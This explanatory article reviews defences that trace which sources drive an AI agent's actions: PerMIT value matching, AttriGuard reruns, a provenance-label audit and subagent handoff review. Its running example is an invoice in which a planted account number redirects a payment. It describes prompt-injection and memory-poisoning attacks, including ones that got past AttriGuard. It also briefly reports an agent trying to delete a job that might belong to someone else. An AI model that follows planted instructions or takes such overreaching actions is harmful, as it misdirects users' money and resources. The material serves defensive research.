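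In 33 scripted tasks, all 119 actions that the system performed had a matching audit record. This is good evidence that the system recorded the links in those tasks, but the test didn't measure whether anyone could use those links to identify the cause of an action.

### Matching values to what the user typed or accepted

A system can avoid the question of influence by checking the final values. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, apply this to an agent's long-term memory, where a planted sentence can remain for weeks before the agent uses it. Their design works as follows:

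1. The harness marks everything from websites, files and tools as untrusted.
2. A separate model, which has no tools of its own, searches the untrusted memory. The main model receives only a placeholder for what it finds.
3. When the main model calls a sensitive tool, the harness compares each value byte for byte with what the user has typed or has already confirmed for that tool. If it matches, no new confirmation is needed.
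4. Any other value goes to a gate, which shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. A person or a model then accepts or refuses it.

In the payment step, "620" would pass because the bookkeeper typed it. Account B-8846 would go to the gate, where the bookkeeper would see that it came from the invoice.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or confirmed it for that tool. The proof-checking program Lean 4 verified the core of the argument. The proof assumes that the harness labels sources correctly, that stored text can't change, and that the gate displays values accurately. No attack succeeded in tests based on Trojan Hippo, an attack that lies dormant in memory until a later session. Language models made the decisions at the gate in those tests, so the result doesn't show how well a busy bookkeeper would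 do.

A second theorem bears more directly on cause. It compares two runs with the same starting point, typed input and random choices, in which only the untrusted content differs. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same answers in both runs, the agent behaves identically. Hidden text therefore can't have caused a difference, but the theorem doesn't identify which displayed values mattered.

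According to Jiang and colleagues, a confirmation under value matching covers one value for one tool, and isn't tied to the argument's position, the task, the purpose, the time or the other arguments. If the bookkeeper confirms "4711" for the payment tool as an invoice number, the agent could later pay 4,711 euros without asking about the amount. An approval bound to the whole call would prevent this.

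A match also doesn't show where the agent got the value. If the user once typed an old account number and an attacker later plants a note with an instruction to use it, the bytes match and the payment passes. "Trusted" here means only that the user typed or accepted the value, which could still be wrong.

### Rerunning the decision with weaker sources

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment on each decision to find out what made the agent choose an action. It rejects simply asking the agent, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction can invent a plausible justification afterwards.

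They define the control effect of the tool results on a call *c* at step *t* as:

*CE*(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent requests the call after reading the tool results as they are, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability that it would request the call if the same results still supplied facts but could no longer steer it. A large difference means the results led the agent to request the call, while a small one is consistent with a call that follows from the user's request.

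Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, and nobody can remove exactly the steering part of a text, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

1. The agent requests a call, and the harness holds it.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results to weaken their pull. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". A stronger setting also weakens stated reasons.
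3. The harness queries the agent again with the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged, but with the rewritten results.
4. If the agent requests the same call, the harness runs it. If it requests the same tool with different arguments, a model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. If the call doesn't survive, the harness blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's task.

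Unless the earlier actions are kept fixed, two runs of an agent can diverge for reasons unrelated to the rewriting, and the difference would look like an effect of the rewriting.

In tests with four language models on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, AttriGuard reduced the success of four standard attacks to 0%. Without AttriGuard, the most effective of these attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. He, Zhu and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (6.6%) with Gemini and six (9.8%) with Llama 3.3. Against three other defences tested with Gemini, it succeeded in 30% to 82% of cases.

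All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Looking something up is a plausible part of many tasks, so the agent still visited the site after the rewriting had removed any pressure. The planted text led to the visit, but the test classified the visit as supported by the user's request.

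The false account number could pass for a similar reason. A user who asks an agent to settle invoices normally expects it to pay the accounts listed on them. After rewriting, the invoice would still list B-8846 as vendor A's new account, and the agent would probably request the same payment. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action or a critical value, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". They removed 62 of the 944 attack cases before testing, either for this reason or because the attacks didn't involve tools. They acknowledge that a causal test can't establish whether text the user has chosen to rely on is genuine.

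AttriGuard also rewrites all the tool results together, so a blocked call shows that something in them drove the action but not which document it was in. Weakening one document at a time might identify it, but this could fail if two invoices contained the same false account number, because the agent could still get the number from the other invoice.

The test also slows the agent down. The average task took 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini, and 41 instead of 14 with Llama. Llama also completed roughly 20% fewer of the harmless travel tasks, because some needed up to 18 tool calls and each call is another chance for the two runs to differ. The researchers suggest asking the user about flagged calls instead of blocking them, which would mean more prompts.

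### An audit of whether models respond to source labels

Correct labels in the prompt would solve much of the problem if models reliably gave each source only the influence it was entitled to. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether models do this with 450 controlled tasks, each requiring one next action. In each task, they examined the choice of tool and of two of its arguments.

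The prompt stated which sources could determine the action. The researchers then added one sentence and labelled it as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one. Only the label differed between versions. Some sentences supported the correct action, such as "C3100 requests an item exchange" when the right tool was the exchange tool. Others, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items", supported a different action.

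The results below combine data from five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With no added sentence, 6.7% of the models' decisions were wrong.

| Added sentence | Wrong when labelled trusted | Wrong when labelled untrusted | Different action under the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct action | 5.7% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Competes with it | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

The 5.4% isn't an error rate, because the models should give an authorised statement more influence than an unauthorised one. Most of the changes were improvements. Switching a competing sentence from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong decision in 4.0% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 1.2%. The models responded to the label more often when the sentence conflicted with the rest of the evidence.

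The models may also have mishandled some of the other 94.6%, because a model that followed the competing sentence under both labels would have chosen the same action twice. The error rates are more informative. Adding a competing sentence marked as untrusted raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, even though the prompt prohibited using it. Labels reduced but didn't eliminate the influence of unauthorised text, which is a good reason for the harness to enforce restrictions itself.

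The written rule about sources also reduced errors. After an untrusted competing sentence, the error rate was 14.9% without the rule and 5.4% with it. The reduction ranged from 18 percentage points for Mistral to none for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Error rates with the rule also varied between models, from under 1% for the smallest Qwen model to 15% for DeepSeek.

A correct action can also hide that an agent would rely on the wrong source if better evidence were missing. In one task, the user asked for two bags on a flight, while an outdated preference in memory was for four. The agent chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's request from the prompt, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of the comparisons in which the researchers removed a piece of valid evidence.

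These rates come from tasks that deliberately mix good and bad sources, so they don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The tests also used open-weight models, not the strongest commercial systems. The label was just a line of text next to the sentence, whereas a real agent might also take cues from whether something arrived through a search, a file or memory.

The rule about which sources count can be hard to apply. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training judged whether each piece of evidence was valid, invalid or neutral for a particular decision, or should be excluded. Their agreement was only 67%. A company that wants software to apply such a rule will probably have to write it more precisely than it would for its own staff.

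### Authorship lost between agents

A correct label of who wrote an instruction can become wrong when one agent passes work to another. In Claude Code, the main agent, or orchestrator, writes instructions for each subagent, and the subagent receives them as the user's message, according to Anthropic's March description of auto mode. A reviewer that sees only the subagent's conversation would conclude that the user had asked for whatever the orchestrator wrote.

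Suppose the orchestrator reads the false bank details and tells a payment subagent to pay account B-8846. In the subagent's conversation, that number seems to come from the user. The other methods would also fail if the company ran them only in that conversation. Value matching would find the number in a "user" message and accept it. AttriGuard's rerun doesn't change the user's request, so it would keep the false account number.

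Anthropic therefore has its automated reviewer check the instruction before the subagent starts, while the instruction is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice. The reviewer can refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks everything the subagent did, in case something it read misled it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the results but still passes them on. Anthropic's article doesn't report separate error rates for these two checks.

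The check at the handoff restores the distinction between the user's words and the agent's, but it can't trace where the values in the instruction came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented a job name that the user hadn't mentioned, because the reviewer never receives tool results.

In practice, the company treats values the user didn't specify as suspect. In one incident adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this, since the job might belong to someone else. This works when the user can easily clarify what to delete, but applied to invoices it would also block correct payments.

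A better arrangement would keep the original label on text as it moves between agents. Agent libOS does this for messages between its processes, so passing a sentence through another agent doesn't make it more trusted. A harness could also give the reviewer a short note, written by trusted software, on whether an account number came from the supplier register or an invoice. The reviewer would then know the number's origin without reading the document. The delegation identifiers described earlier don't provide this, because they show whose authority an agent acted on, not who wrote its instructions.

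### What no benchmark yet tests

The studies above each test one part of the chain of provenance from a source to an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks or datasets, and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain. They also found few systems that report records protected against tampering.

The survey is not exhaustive. The researchers started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions, and they warn that work missing from their tables may still exist. They also rated the benchmarks themselves, without an independent second rater. Still, the gap is consistent with the individual studies. For instance, AttriGuard's tests measure whether attacks succeed, not whether the system correctly identifies the sentence responsible.

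In a complete test on the invoice task, researchers would plant a false account number in one of several documents and let the agent pass it through memory, a plan, a person's edit and a subagent. They would then ask the system to identify the document, the person who made the edit and the effect of each on the payment. To score the answers, they would need to know what the agent would have done without each source, which requires many reruns.

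The invented company can avoid much of this difficulty for payments. The audit by Liao and colleagues starts from a rule about which sources may determine each tool and each argument, and the company can write a similar rule. Under that rule, the user's request could determine whether a payment is made, and only the supplier register could determine the account. Software can then compare the payment's account with the register and reject B-8846, whatever led the agent to choose it. There is no such register for checking an email to the auditor, so the company still needs to know that the bookkeeper wrote "summary totals only" and to keep her authorship recorded with the instruction.
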